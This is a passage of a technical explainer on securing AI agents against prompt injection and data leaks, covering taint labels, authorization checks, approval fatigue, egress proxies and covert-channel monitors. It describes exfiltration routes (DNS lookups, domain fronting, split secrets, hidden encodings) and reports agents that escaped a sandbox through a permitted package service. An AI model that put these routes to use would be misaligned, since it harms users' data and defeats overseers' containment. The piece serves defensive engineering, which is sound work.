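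The ticket's text could still cause harm by supplying a value that the plan uses. If the plan took the recipient's address from that text, a stranger could choose where the email went. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and who may read it. Labels that mark data as secret or untrusted and follow it through a program are often called taint labels. Before each call, a policy checks the labels on the arguments. For example, it could block an email that would send Anna's record to anyone not permitted to read it, or one whose recipient address came from a ticket.

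The labels have to survive when the program combines values. Nikolaou and colleagues, whose system extends CaMeL, rank labels from most to least trusted and give each result the least trusted label among its inputs. If a higher number means less trust, a value $y$ computed from $x_1, \dots, x_n$ has the label

$$L(y) = \max\big(L(x_1), \dots, L(x_n)\big)$$

In the plan, `COURIER_SITE` is trusted but `parcel` comes from the reader, so the combined web address counts as untrusted. A policy could still allow the request because the site is fixed. This approach is called information-flow control.

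CaMeL's main guarantee is that untrusted text cannot add steps to the plan, provided the user's request is honest and the interpreter works correctly. The data is only as safe as the policies someone writes for it. CaMeL also doesn't check that values are true, so a false courier page could still lead the agent to give Anna the wrong delivery date.

Later work found that the labels can miss the influence of untrusted data. Suppose a plan sets `refund` to "no" and then changes it to "yes" if the ticket contains a complaint. If there is no complaint, that second step never runs and `refund` keeps its trusted label, even though the ticket's text determined its value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which treats such systems mathematically, notes that leaking a single yes-or-no answer this way would be unremarkable. But CaMeL retries after a failure, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) warns that repeated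 retries can leak more. That paper extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents and accepts that untrusted data may still choose between branches already in the plan, so a stranger's ticket might trigger a refund if the plan includes that branch.

CaMeL's main drawback is that it leaves more legitimate tasks unfinished. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* found that it held attack success below 0.3% but lowered benign utility by 16 to 40 percentage points. The loss was greatest on AgentDyn, probably because a plan written in advance has no steps for unexpected events, such as a courier page that asks the agent to confirm the address first.

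Nikolaou and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that CaMeL discovers a forbidden step only when it reaches it. Their system converts the plan into a map of possible paths and checks rules on all of them before any tool runs. One of their rules, from a security team's work, is

$$\text{Always}\big(\text{open}(ticket) \Rightarrow \text{Eventually}(\text{closed}(ticket))\big)$$

If a ticket is open at any point, the plan must close it later. If a path breaks a rule, the system describes that path to the model and asks for a new plan. To keep the map finite, the system assumes that loops can repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

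### Influence and permission

The support agent has to be influenced by the ticket to do its job, because the ticket tells it which parcel is late. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, published in August 2026, separates the question of whether a text caused a call from the question of whether the user authorized it. In the paper's notation,

$$\text{Induced}(c, O) \not\Rightarrow \text{Permitted}_U(c)$$

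A tool response $O$ may lead the agent to make the call $c$, but this does not mean that the user's request $U$ permits it. Nor does it make the call forbidden. The support agent could make all four kinds of call:

| Call | Caused by the ticket's text? | Authorized by the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the tracking page for the parcel in the ticket | Yes | Yes |
| Email the customer's record to a stranger named in the ticket | Yes | No |
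| Look up the customer attached to the ticket | No | Yes |
| Email the customer's record to the courier because the tracking page is down | No | No |

A defense that blocks calls because untrusted text caused them could stop the first and would miss the last. The paper's own system, SARA, checks authorization as follows:

1. A model turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted effects and the people or objects they may involve.
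2. A separate model call examines each tool response without the user's task. It records any action that the text urges, along with the proposed arguments, but does not decide whether the text is malicious.
3. SARA keeps a history of calls that it allowed and that succeeded.
4. Once a response has urged an action, every later call with real effects must fit the contract and follow from the history. Each argument must come from the user's request, the history or a safe default.

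SARA also doesn't trust a suspicious value just because it appears again. If a ticket asks the agent to write to a certain address, finding that address in a later tool response does not authorize the email. This could block legitimate work. Suppose Anna's ticket says "please email me at anna.keller@example.com", and the same address is on file. The employee's request doesn't mention the address, so SARA might reject the reply, while the fixed rule for `send_email` would allow it.

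The table shows the paper's results for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. MELON tests influence by rerunning the agent with the user's task hidden and checking whether it still makes the same call.

| Defense | AgentDojo benign utility | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn benign utility | AgentDyn attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.68% | 33.28% | 78.96% | 30.91% |
| CaMeL | 71.74% | 0.28% | 49.41% | 0.21% |
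| MELON | 80.43% | 0.71% | 58.63% | 0.48% |
| ClawGuard | 84.06% | 7.00% | 65.48% | 6.56% |
| SARA | 81.16% | 0.62% | 67.14% | 0.63% |

MELON and SARA stopped about the same share of attacks, but SARA completed more of the harmless tasks on AgentDyn, which supports the paper's case for checking permission instead of influence alone. Influence is still useful evidence. When the researchers removed the record of urged actions, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attack success rose from 0.06% to 3.37% on AgentDojo and from 0.17% to 3.02% on AgentDyn.

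SARA roughly doubled the amount of text the models had to process. Its checks rely on model judgments, so it offers no guarantee like CaMeL's. The test used four fixed attack wordings, so it did not cover attackers who adapt.

### When a person decides

Any system that can request human approval needs someone to respond, and people tire of responding. Assaraf found that requiring approval for every action on a company's live systems made agents nearly useless during incidents, because even routine checks had to wait. He recommends letting agents read approved data freely and reserving human approval for actions that are irreversible or could do widespread damage.

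*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system that uses a similar policy. Its agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. They must ask before submitting a job or writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, partly because a write there could change the agent's own permissions. For the support agent, refunds and changes to a customer's address would warrant approval, but looking up a parcel would not.

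There is good evidence that people approve tool calls too readily. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced one ordinary prompt during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it, while the model judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

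Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was about to make the judge the default for many users. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were supposed to be obvious. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a separate comparison by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. They explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

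These results show that a model judge can do better than a distracted person, but not that it does better than a careful one. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Users may review a request more carefully when it covers the whole task than when it covers a single call. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Some of those rejections are probably about quality, not safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, proposes that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start. It also found that developers who watch the agent's output, ready to interrupt, review approval requests less closely.

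A prompt that reads "Allow `send_email`?" gives the employee almost nothing to judge. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four approval screens, the fullest of which shows the call's arguments, the relevant policy, the earlier steps that led to the call and their combined consequence. For an email with an unfamiliar link, the support agent's prompt could say:

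> This email to Anna Keller links to parcel-refunds.example, which is not on the approved list. The link first appeared in the text of ticket 5120. If you approve, the customer will receive the email from our address.

Ordinary code should fill in these facts from the call itself, because an agent that has followed a planted instruction may also describe its action misleadingly. The wording should also not push the employee toward a decision. The experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) described each action without recommending approval.

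Some approvals will still be wrong, so *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends ways to undo an agent's actions. The company can't take an email back from Anna's inbox, but its mail server could hold each approved message for a few minutes so the employee can cancel it.

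## How does an egress firewall for agents work?

An egress firewall controls which outbound connections and data may leave the agent's environment, whichever program opened the connections. Tool-call approval doesn't do this because it only determines which function may run. An approved shell command can start another program, and a tool-call hook has no record of the connections that program opens.

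### One request to the courier

Suppose the support agent's `http_get` tool runs inside a sandbox and requests the page `track.courier.example/track/PX48213`. With an egress firewall in place, the request takes this path:

1. The tool tries to open a connection. The sandbox has no route to the internet or to the company's own network, so a direct attempt fails. The one exit is a local channel to a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs.
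2. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot change its rules. The tool asks it for a connection to `track.courier.example` on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.
3. The proxy compares the name and port with its allowlist and refuses anything that is not there.
4. The proxy looks the name up in DNS, the internet's directory of names and numeric addresses. It refuses to go on if the answer is an internal address.
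5. It inspects as much of the request as it can read.
6. It connects to the address it has just checked, passes the request on and logs the decision.

Step 3 should come before step 4 because a DNS lookup sends the name outside, so a proxy that looked up names before checking them would leak any data the agent had put in them. In step 6, the proxy should reuse the address from step 4 because a domain's owner can change the answer between lookups.

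### Why a proxy setting is not enforcement

A common way to send traffic through a proxy is to set an environment variable such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which programs can ignore. Anthropic notes that most common tools follow the variable, but that the built-in `fetch` function of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, ignores it by default. An agent that writes its own code can also clear the variable. If the sandbox still has an ordinary network connection, programs that don't use the variable connect directly to the internet, and the proxy doesn't log their traffic.

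Enforcing the firewall means removing every route out except the proxy, and Anthropic's deployment guide describes several ways to do this. A container can have no network at all, with only the proxy's socket (the local channel in step 1) mounted inside it. A virtual machine can have a single channel to its host and no network card. In a cloud, the agent can run in a private network with no internet gateway, behind firewall rules that block everything except the proxy. A company can also redirect outbound connections to a transparent proxy, which works even if the program isn't configured to use one.

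Once the other routes are gone, a program that ignores the variable gets an error instead of a connection, which breaks some legitimate tools. In Claude Code's sandbox, most database drivers and plain `ssh` cannot connect even to a permitted site. Docker, whose software runs programs in containers, also blocks raw TCP and UDP connections from its agent sandboxes to outside services, so everything has to go through an HTTP proxy. When a tool fails this way, people are tempted to exempt it from the sandbox, which lets it connect anywhere.

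A company can test its setup in a minute by running a program that ignores the proxy environment variable. If the program still reaches the internet, the setup doesn't force traffic through the proxy.

### Names, addresses and DNS

Traditional firewall rules list numeric addresses. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) explains why such rules suit agents badly: outside services go by name and their addresses change, so the list soon becomes wrong. The paper describes a design for agents on Kubernetes, the software many companies use to run containers across groups of machines. The design uses Cilium, a networking tool that accepts rules such as "allow this name". Cilium watches the DNS answers for that name and permits the addresses in them. However, many sites can share one address, so permitting it for one site opens it for the others. A proxy that handles each connection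 by name avoids this problem.

DNS needs its own rule. If the sandbox can look up any name, it can send out data in the name itself without opening a connection to the recipient, because the query eventually reaches a server run by the domain's owner. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to designated trusted resolvers, the servers that answer DNS queries. This provides only limited protection, since a trusted resolver normally forwards queries it cannot answer.

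The Kubernetes design leaves this gap open. Its sample policy lets the agent connect only to the cluster's DNS server, a tool gateway and one model provider, but it permits DNS lookups of every name. Unless something else filters those lookups, a fully compromised agent could use them to leak data, even though the paper's guarantees are meant to hold against such an agent. A small change to the policy would fix this by permitting lookups of only the gateway and the model provider. A sandbox with no DNS, whose proxy does the lookups, also avoids the problem. httpjail, an experimental open-source tool that denies all web requests by default, lists protection against DNS leaks among its features.

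### Encrypted traffic

Nearly all web traffic now uses TLS, the encryption behind `https` addresses. A proxy that does not decrypt this traffic opens a tunnel and passes encrypted bytes in both directions.

| What the proxy can check | Without decryption | With decryption |
|---|---|---|
| Site and port | Yes, but only as the program states them | Yes, including the site named inside the request |
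| Method (such as GET to read, POST to send) | No | Yes |
| Path and other text in the web address | No | Yes |
| Secrets or personal data in the body | No | Yes, if a detector recognizes them |
| Amount of data | Approximately | Yes |

The first row omits a weakness called domain fronting. Some hosting networks serve many sites from the same machines, so a program can ask the proxy for a permitted site and name a different one inside the encrypted request. Anthropic acknowledges that code in its sandbox might be able to use this technique to reach sites outside the allowlist.

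Pipelock, the open-source filter for agents' traffic, compares the hostname a program gives the proxy with the one it sends at the start of the encrypted connection. Pipelock's configuration guide says this check blocks domain fronting, but that seems overstated. In the usual form of domain fronting, those two names match and only the encrypted request names a different host, so a proxy has to decrypt the traffic to catch it.

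To decrypt traffic, the company creates its own certificate authority, which issues the certificates that sites use to prove their identity, and sets the sandbox to trust it. When `http_get` connects to the courier, the proxy presents its own certificate for the courier's site. It decrypts the request, checks it and sends it to the courier over a second encrypted connection. Someone has to manage the certificates, and programs that accept only a site's original certificate will stop working. The proxy also handles every password and customer detail in readable form, which makes it an attractive target for attackers.

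The support agent could work without interception because the company wrote `http_get` and can have it send unencrypted requests to the proxy over the local channel, leaving the proxy to encrypt them. Claude Code has an option like this for its requests to the model. This approach works only for software whose connections the company controls. The company still has to decrypt traffic from a sandbox that runs arbitrary code if it wants to inspect the contents.

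When the proxy can read requests, it can apply rules to their method and path. For the courier, a rule could permit only GET requests whose path is `/track/` followed by a parcel number.

### Internal addresses, size limits and failures

A proxy usually has broader network access than the sandbox it serves. If the proxy will connect to any address, the agent can use it to reach the company's internal systems. The most dangerous target is often the cloud metadata service, an internal address from which programs on a cloud machine can obtain credentials. An allowlist of domain names doesn't fully prevent this, because a permitted name can resolve to an internal address.

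Claude Code's proxy therefore looks up each permitted name and refuses the connection if the name resolves only to local addresses, including the metadata service's. Anthropic added this check fairly recently, and earlier versions connected to whatever address a permitted name resolved to. The proxy still allows permitted names that resolve to addresses on the company's private network, which is often what the company wants, and it skips the check when it forwards traffic to a second, corporate proxy. Pipelock blocks private addresses, but according to its listing on Glama, a directory of agent tools, it makes an exception for tool servers that the user has configured. It still blocks the metadata service in those cases.

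Size limits restrict how much data can leave through a permitted site. Pipelock has a data budget for each domain and limits the length of web addresses and the rate of requests. A budget of 100 kilobytes a day would stop an agent from copying the whole customer database to the courier, but one customer's record may take up only a kilobyte, so it could still get through. Pipelock also measures how random the text in an address looks, since encoded data tends to look more random than ordinary words. Parcel numbers look fairly random too, so a support desk could need to tune this check.

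The firewall also needs a rule for what happens when it fails. Help Net Security reports that Pipelock blocks a request if a check times out, the body is too large, or the content is compressed in a way it can't read. By contrast, if a required component is missing and the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default. A company that relies on the sandbox has to change a setting so that Claude Code refuses to start instead.

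A bug can have the same result. GitLab's security advisory *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a fault that Anthropic has fixed in its open-source sandbox software. If the policy listed no permitted domains, the software did not properly enforce the network limits, so the strictest possible policy could let requests out. An empty allowlist is a good test case for any egress firewall.

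### A default-deny policy for the support agent

In this policy, only `http_get` runs inside the sandbox. The tools for tickets, customer records and email run elsewhere, behind an internal gateway.

```
at the edge of the sandbox:
    to the proxy                        ALLOW
    anything else, including DNS        DENY

at the proxy:
    tool gateway                        ALLOW calls to the approved tools
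    model provider                      ALLOW POST to the model, with the company's key
    track.courier.example, port 443     ALLOW GET /track/<2 letters, 5 digits>

no other text in the address, no body,

at most 60 requests an hour
    any other name                      DENY without looking it up

    if an outside name resolves to an internal address:    DENY
    if the proxy cannot read or check the request:         DENY
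```

Five requests show how it works:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking page for PX48213 | Allow | It fits the courier rule |
| The same page with Anna's name added to the address | Deny | The path contains extra text |
| A page on a stranger's site | Deny | The site is not on the list |
| The cloud metadata service | Deny | No rule permits it |
| `send_email` to a stranger with Anna's record in the body | Allow | It is a call to an approved tool |

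The last row is not a mistake. Stopping that email falls to the policy on `send_email`.

The courier rule also leaves a narrow leak. The agent could request invented parcel numbers, each of which carries a little information to anyone who can read the courier's logs. Two letters and five digits allow $26^2 \times 10^5$ combinations, or about 26 bits per request:

$$60 \times \log_2\left(26^2 \times 10^5\right) \approx 1{,}560 \text{ bits an hour} \approx 195 \text{ bytes an hour}$$

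That is enough room for several names and addresses, so even a strict fixed rule only limits a leak, although an attacker would probably look for something easier. Permitting only the parcel number on the open ticket would prevent the leak, but that rule has to change with the task.

### Three implementations and their gaps

Anthropic released its sandbox software in October 2025, partly to reduce permission prompts. Its announcement, *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), reports that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in internal use. Testers in Anthropic's later experiment caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, so a cut of that size might make people more careful with the prompts that remain. The announcement doesn't say how many developers took part or over what period. It also doesn't report how many attacks the sandbox stopped, so the 84% is evidence only about convenience.

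The software uses operating system features to confine a command and every program it starts. On Linux, the command runs in a separate network space with no outside connection. On a Mac, the operating system blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. The sandbox also restricts which files a command can change. Anthropic argues that the network and file restrictions depend on each other. For example, an agent that can edit startup files or its own settings could give itself network access the next time the program runs.

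Anthropic's current documentation warns that the sandbox is not a complete isolation boundary, although the announcement claims that it fully isolates even a successful prompt injection. The largest gap is that, inside Claude Code, the sandbox covers only shell commands. The web-fetching tool, the file tools, local tool servers and hooks all run outside it, and the list of permitted domains does not apply to them. Li and colleagues found the opposite gap, where shell commands reached an internal address that the web tool would have refused.

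The sandbox is also off by default and does not run natively on Windows. When a command fails inside it, the agent may ask to rerun the command without the sandbox. If the user has already approved a general rule for that command, such as "allow `curl`", the second attempt runs with no prompt and no network limits. An administrator can turn these retries off. To cover the other tools, a company can run all of Claude Code inside the sandbox software, or in a container or virtual machine, as Anthropic recommends for unattended work.

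Another weakness is that once a user approves a new site, the sandbox permits it for the rest of the session. NVIDIA's guidance calls for approval of every connection that breaks the isolation rules, and NVIDIA considers a single approval for many later uses inadequate. This stricter rule would bring back many of the prompts that the sandbox removed.

Pipelock focuses on the contents of traffic. It passes each request through 11 layers of checks, including a domain blocklist, a search for credentials and data budgets. Its developer, Joshua Waldrep, told Help Net Security that most security tools for agents work only if the agent keeps calling them, which is why he placed Pipelock outside the agent.

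But Pipelock does not block the other routes by itself. The company has to block them with container settings or firewall rules, or an agent can bypass the filter. Decryption is also off by default, so Pipelock checks encrypted tunnels only by site and address and can't search the body of an ordinary encrypted request for credentials. Turning decryption on weakens Pipelock's separation of secrets from network access, because the proxy then reads every secret that passes through it and holds the certificate authority's private key.

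Podala Narasimha's architecture gives the agent almost no network access. The agent can't reach any website or the system that controls the cluster. Every action goes through a gateway that checks the tool and its arguments, and separate tool servers hold the credentials. Code that the agent writes runs in a second sandbox, normally with no outside access. If a task needs the internet, the request should go through a proxy that inspects it and should require human approval.

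The paper analyzes an attack in which a tool server turns malicious after approval and tells the agent to send it a secret. The gateway detects that the tool's description has changed and suspends the server. In addition, no tool returns secrets to the agent, and the server can't contact outside addresses. That last defense assumes the server runs inside the company's cluster. If the tool runs on its vendor's machines, the vendor receives whatever the agent puts in the call.

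Support for the design varies by cloud. Google's and Microsoft's Kubernetes services have their own rules for outbound domain names, though Google's cover at most 50 addresses per name and Microsoft charges extra for the feature. The built-in network rules on Amazon's service do not support domain names, so companies using it have to add Cilium or a proxy. The paper did not measure attack success or delay. It proposes testing each layer with the layers above it switched off, which would be a good way to check whether the layers are independent.

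### When a permitted service becomes the way out

All three designs depend on a list of permitted destinations. Data sent to a legitimate destination can still reach an attacker in three main ways.

An allowed service may host the attacker's account. Anyone can open an account on GitHub, so a firewall that allows `github.com` also allows access to an attacker's project there. Anthropic and Docker warn about this.

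The service may fetch other addresses on request, as Microsoft Teams did in the EchoLeak attack.

An agent may also take over a service it is allowed to reach. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the one service their sandbox let them use to install software packages, according to OpenAI and to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026).

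Based on this, GitLab, which makes software for developers, argues that people writing an allowlist should ask what each entry can reach, and not only what data could leave through it, as they usually do. Its reason is that an agent that takes over a permitted service gains that service's connections. Rapid7, a security company, likewise counts package mirrors and build systems as part of the security boundary when they sit between a capable agent and the internet.

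The argument is easy to write down. Let $A$ be the list of permitted services, and let $E$ be those the agent can get to act on its behalf, through either a feature or a flaw. The agent's true reach is then

$$R(\text{agent}) = A \cup \bigcup_{s \in E} R(s)$$

where $R(s)$ is everything that service $s$ can reach. If $E$ is empty, the allowlist means what it says. If $E$ contains one service with open internet access, the agent can reach the whole internet.

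The dispute is about $E$. A company can look up which services fetch addresses on request, but it can't list flaws that nobody has found yet. GitLab advises treating any service that an untrusted program can reach as if it faced the internet. This seems reasonable even for the support agent. The courier's site may well have a harmless-looking feature that fetches a web address. Without one, a planted sentence in a ticket would have to lead the agent to find a new flaw in the site, but OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws without any attacker asking them to.

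### Narrowing what a permitted service can do

Account-specific rules keep the agent from sending data to a stranger's account on an allowed site. In the cloud version of Claude Code, a credential broker handles all traffic to and from GitHub. It checks the repository and the branch (the version of the code that the agent may change) before adding the real credential, so a push to a stranger's repository fails even though that repository is also on GitHub. The support agent's model provider needs a similar rule. If the proxy replaces any key the agent supplies with the company's own, data cannot reach a stranger's account with that provider.

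These rules protect well, but someone has to write them for each service, and the proxy must be able to read the requests. They also don't help if the attacker can read something in the right account, such as a public comment page, or if the service itself has a flaw.

Restricting agents to read-only methods takes less work. A proxy that permits only GET requests stops an agent from uploading files or changing records, as long as the service follows the convention that GET only reads. The agent can still leak data in the URLs it requests. The ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce only needed an image to load, which is an ordinary read. Restricting methods also doesn't make a flawed service safe. OpenAI had blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted the kinds of request its agents could send to the package service, but a separate flaw in that service gave the agents internet access within days.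 GitLab still recommends blocking administrative routes that download clients never use, which is worthwhile because it removes some flaws with almost no effort.

A mirror is a local copy of an outside service, such as a store of approved software packages. If the mirror has no internet access, $R(s)$ shrinks to whatever the mirror can reach inside the company, so an agent that takes it over gains almost nothing. A separate program outside the sandbox fetches new packages and copies them in, and it must not accept requests from the agent. Jason Keirstead, an executive at the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that OpenAI's sandboxed agents didn't need a caching proxy.

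With a mirror, the agent can use only packages that someone has already copied, so it lacks any that nobody anticipated and gets security updates late. As a compromise, GitLab suggests letting the package proxy connect only to the public package registries it serves. An agent that took over the proxy could still reach those registries, and anyone can publish to many of them. The mirror should also not store anything for the agent, because shared storage that agents can write to lets data move between sandboxes.

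A mirror can't hold a live website, but the support desk might not need live data. Every hour, a small program could fetch the status of all open parcels and save it in the company's own database. The agent would look up PX48213 there, and the company could remove the courier's website from the allowlist. An answer up to an hour old is good enough for most questions about a late parcel.

GitLab also suggests monitoring the proxy. A package proxy's normal traffic is predictable, with short connections, small downloads and few errors. Alerts could go off when a connection stays open, a lot of data leaves, a program asks for many packages that don't exist, or anything calls an administrative route. The monitor has to be separate because a compromised proxy can falsify its own logs. Monitoring would work much less well for an agent that browses freely, since its normal traffic has no regular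 pattern. It is also poor at catching small thefts, because one customer's record can leave in a single short request that looks like any other.

Even after these changes, the support agent's allowlist still contains the model provider, which receives Anna Keller's record as part of the agent's context. No egress rule can prevent this without stopping the agent. Podala Narasimha lists this exposure as a remaining risk and relies on contracts and on keeping sensitive data out of the context. A company that runs the model on its own machines can remove the provider from the allowlist too.

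## When should the egress rules change during a task?

The fixed courier rule lets the support agent request any parcel number, even an invented one, because nobody can know in advance which parcel the next ticket will be about. An adaptive egress firewall has rules that change with the task or with what the agent has read. The changes are of three kinds:

- The task sets the destinations. When an employee opens Anna Keller's ticket, the firewall permits the tracking page for her parcel and no other.
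- Access narrows after the agent reads secret or untrusted data.
- Limits on volume or on the number of requests run down as the agent uses them.

### One ticket, four sets of rules

Here the firewall gets its facts from the ticket system and the order database, not from the agent. The proxy enforces the web rules, and the tool gateway enforces the rest.

| Point in the task | What the agent has read | Web | Email | Courier case |
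|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ticket | The employee's request | Any public page on the courier's site, 20 requests | Address on file | None |
| After the ticket | A stranger's text | Tracking page for PX48213, 5 requests | Address on file | None |
| After the customer record | A stranger's text and private data | The same page, 2 requests | Address on file, one message | None |
| After an approval | The same | The same | The same | One case, with name and delivery address, within ten minutes |

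Until the employee approves a case, no row permits more than the row above it. If the tracking page shows that the parcel is lost, the agent asks to open a case, and the employee's approval permits one more call. Because the rules narrow, the agent can't open the courier's page about a strike once it has read the ticket, even though that page might have explained the delay.

### Taking destinations from the request

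Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, built a system that writes rules of this sort for each task. It checks tool calls, not network connections, but a proxy could use the same destinations as its allowlist. The system works like this:

1. A language model extracts facts from the user's request alone, such as recipients, account numbers and web addresses, and stores them in a table.
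2. A model writes policies for the task, using those facts and the descriptions of the tools.
3. Before each tool call, the system treats the call as a proposed new row in a database. Ordinary code checks the row, and the records its values came from, against the policies. Some policies also ask a model a question, such as whether a file contains a password.
4. If the call breaks a policy, the system blocks it and sends the agent the broken rule and the records that could supply an acceptable value. The agent then writes a database query that takes the arguments from those records, and the system checks the result again.

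The instructions for writing policies distinguish three situations for any tool that sends data or money to someone:

| The user's request | Policy |
|---|---|
| Names the recipient | The recipient must match exactly |
| Gives no reason to send anything | Block every call to the tool |
| Requires a recipient from a document, such as a bill | The recipient must appear in what a named tool returned, and a model must judge that no injection planted it |

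For the request "Please buy a smart watch for me", the model wrote six policies. Five blocked all web visits, web forms, emails, money transfers and password changes. The sixth let the agent add a product to the cart only if it came from a search result about smart watches. Blocking web visits violated the model's instructions, which were to allow them when the request names no site, because following links is a normal part of many tasks. A company using this method should probably have someone read the policies before they take effect.

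The support agent's request, "Answer ticket 5120", doesn't name a recipient. If the policy takes the recipient from the ticket, any address in the ticket's text passes the first check, and that could include a stranger's as well as Anna's. Only the model's judgment would then protect the record. A better policy would require the address to come from the record that `get_customer` returned.

### Safety and completed tasks

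The agent, running the open-weight model Qwen3 235B, completed 61% of tasks on AgentDyn, and no attacks succeeded. Summers and colleagues compared this result with those of nine other defenses, including CaMeL. Six stopped most attacks but left many tasks unfinished, and the other three allowed about as many attacks as no defense.

The next table shows average changes, in percentage points, across the models tested. AgentLeak measures whether agents reveal more private data than a task requires, and WildClawBench tests agents that run on OpenClaw.

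| Benchmark | Change in tasks completed | Change in attack success |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, office tasks | +12.7 | −23.7 |
| AgentDyn | +6.5 | −40.9 |
| AgentLeak | Not measured | −66.9 |
| WildClawBench, 10 safety tasks | +8 | −25 |

Defenses rarely increase task completion, and a further test on AgentDyn suggests that the explanatory messages caused the increase here. Task completion fell by 36.2 points when the system ended the run at the first policy violation. It fell by 10.5 points when the system gave the agent a vague message that it had violated a security policy, and rose by 6.5 points when the message was specific. Attack success was close to zero in all three versions, so the messages affected task completion but had hardly any effect on safety.

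The system may do worse outside these tests. AgentDojo and AgentDyn used one fixed attack wording, so they did not test it against an attacker who adapts to the policies. The researchers also gave the policy-writing model hand-checked examples from each benchmark, and a company with a new kind of task would have to produce its own. Some AgentDyn documents contain both an injection and information the agent needs. For those, the system relied on a model to detect instructions in the text, which has the same weaknesses as any such filter. The policies were also sometimes too strict, which lowered task completion for one model, Kimi K2.5, on AgentDojo.

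### Narrowing after the agent reads something

The user's request can't determine every egress rule in advance, because the risk of each request the agent makes also depends on what is in its context at that point. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads public documents and then looks up employees' salaries. The lookup succeeds but permanently marks the session as confidential, so the system blocks the agent when it later tries to upload a file to a cloud service.

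The rule in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) is more permissive. It lets the agent read any file and blocks `send_email` only once the context contains both untrusted text and sensitive data. This suits an agent that rarely handles both. The support agent reads a stranger's ticket and a customer's record every time, so the rule would block every reply.

A rule that compares the data with the destination would work better here. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine that monitors agents at the system level, includes sample rules that let an agent write to a file if the file's confidentiality level is at least as high as anything the agent has read. With a separate label for each customer, a similar rule for email would let Anna's data go to Anna but not to the courier. However, *Tether*'s sample policy allows actions that no rule covers, and an egress firewall should block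 them.

A destination rule still needs a second control that examines the contents of each request. In the test setup of *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), an agent may send public results to one service but may not send it a secret, and the installed destination check doesn't enforce that restriction.

### Data that leaves in pieces

Content scanning can miss data that an agent sends in pieces. A scanner that looks for 16-digit card numbers finds nothing in a request with only four of the digits, and four digits in a web address could be a year or a page number. The firewall could join a session's requests before scanning them, but this works only if the pieces arrive in a recognizable order and form.

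*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured leaks from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that summarized web pages while its context held a secret. The model contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%) when pages contained planted instructions, and in none of 120 runs with clean pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary the user received looked harmless, so a filter on the agent's answers would have missed them. The researchers deliberately made the conditions easy for the attacker, and a newer model would probably resist more often.

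When the attack split the secret into pieces, the first request exposed sensitive data in 26.3% of runs, compared with 96.7% when it sent the secret whole. Splitting also made the attack fail more often. The 26.3% figure is doubtful because the paper reports a lower rate, 15.8%, for the first three requests combined. Under the paper's own definition, that rate can't be lower, since the three requests include the first.

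In a separate test with 30 runs per defense, an allowlist blocked every leak, while two thirds of the attacks still succeeded with a security warning in the prompt. This was an easy case for the allowlist because the attacker's domain was not on it. Two content filters also blocked every leak, but the test did not include data split into pieces.

Lan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using taint labels to track where data came from. A four-character fragment may look harmless, but its label would still show that untrusted text influenced the request. However, nobody can reliably trace which parts of a model's context produced a given argument, so to be safe, the firewall has to label every request made after the model reads untrusted text. A theft and an ordinary visit to the tracking page then get the same label, and the firewall still needs an exact destination to tell them apart.

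### A monitor for hidden channels

An agent can also hide data in messages that look normal, for example through invisible characters, the choice between two synonyms, tiny color changes in an image or the time between messages. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor for these channels.

Outgoing text passes through up to ten stages. Some look for suspicious content, such as credentials or long encoded blocks. Others rewrite the message, for instance by deleting invisible characters or replacing synonyms with one standard word. The last stages control when and how often messages leave.

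The monitor also keeps a budget of hidden bits for each destination. A scanner estimates the maximum number of bits each message could hide and subtracts that number from the budget, which refills at a set rate. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. This puts some limit on how much data can leak through encodings the scanner does not recognize, if its estimates are high enough.

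Metere argues that no classifier can reliably distinguish a genuine image or audio recording from one made to carry data. The monitor therefore alters every such file unless a trusted program, such as the company's own chart software, has signed it. The monitor rounds each color value in an image to one of 64 levels and removes sounds that people can't hear.

To test the monitor, Metere wrote 15 programs that hide random bits, with a receiver for each, and measured how much information got through. If $X$ is a hidden bit and $Y$ is the bit that the receiver recovers, the remaining capacity is the amount that $Y$ reveals about $X$, known as mutual information:

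$$I = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

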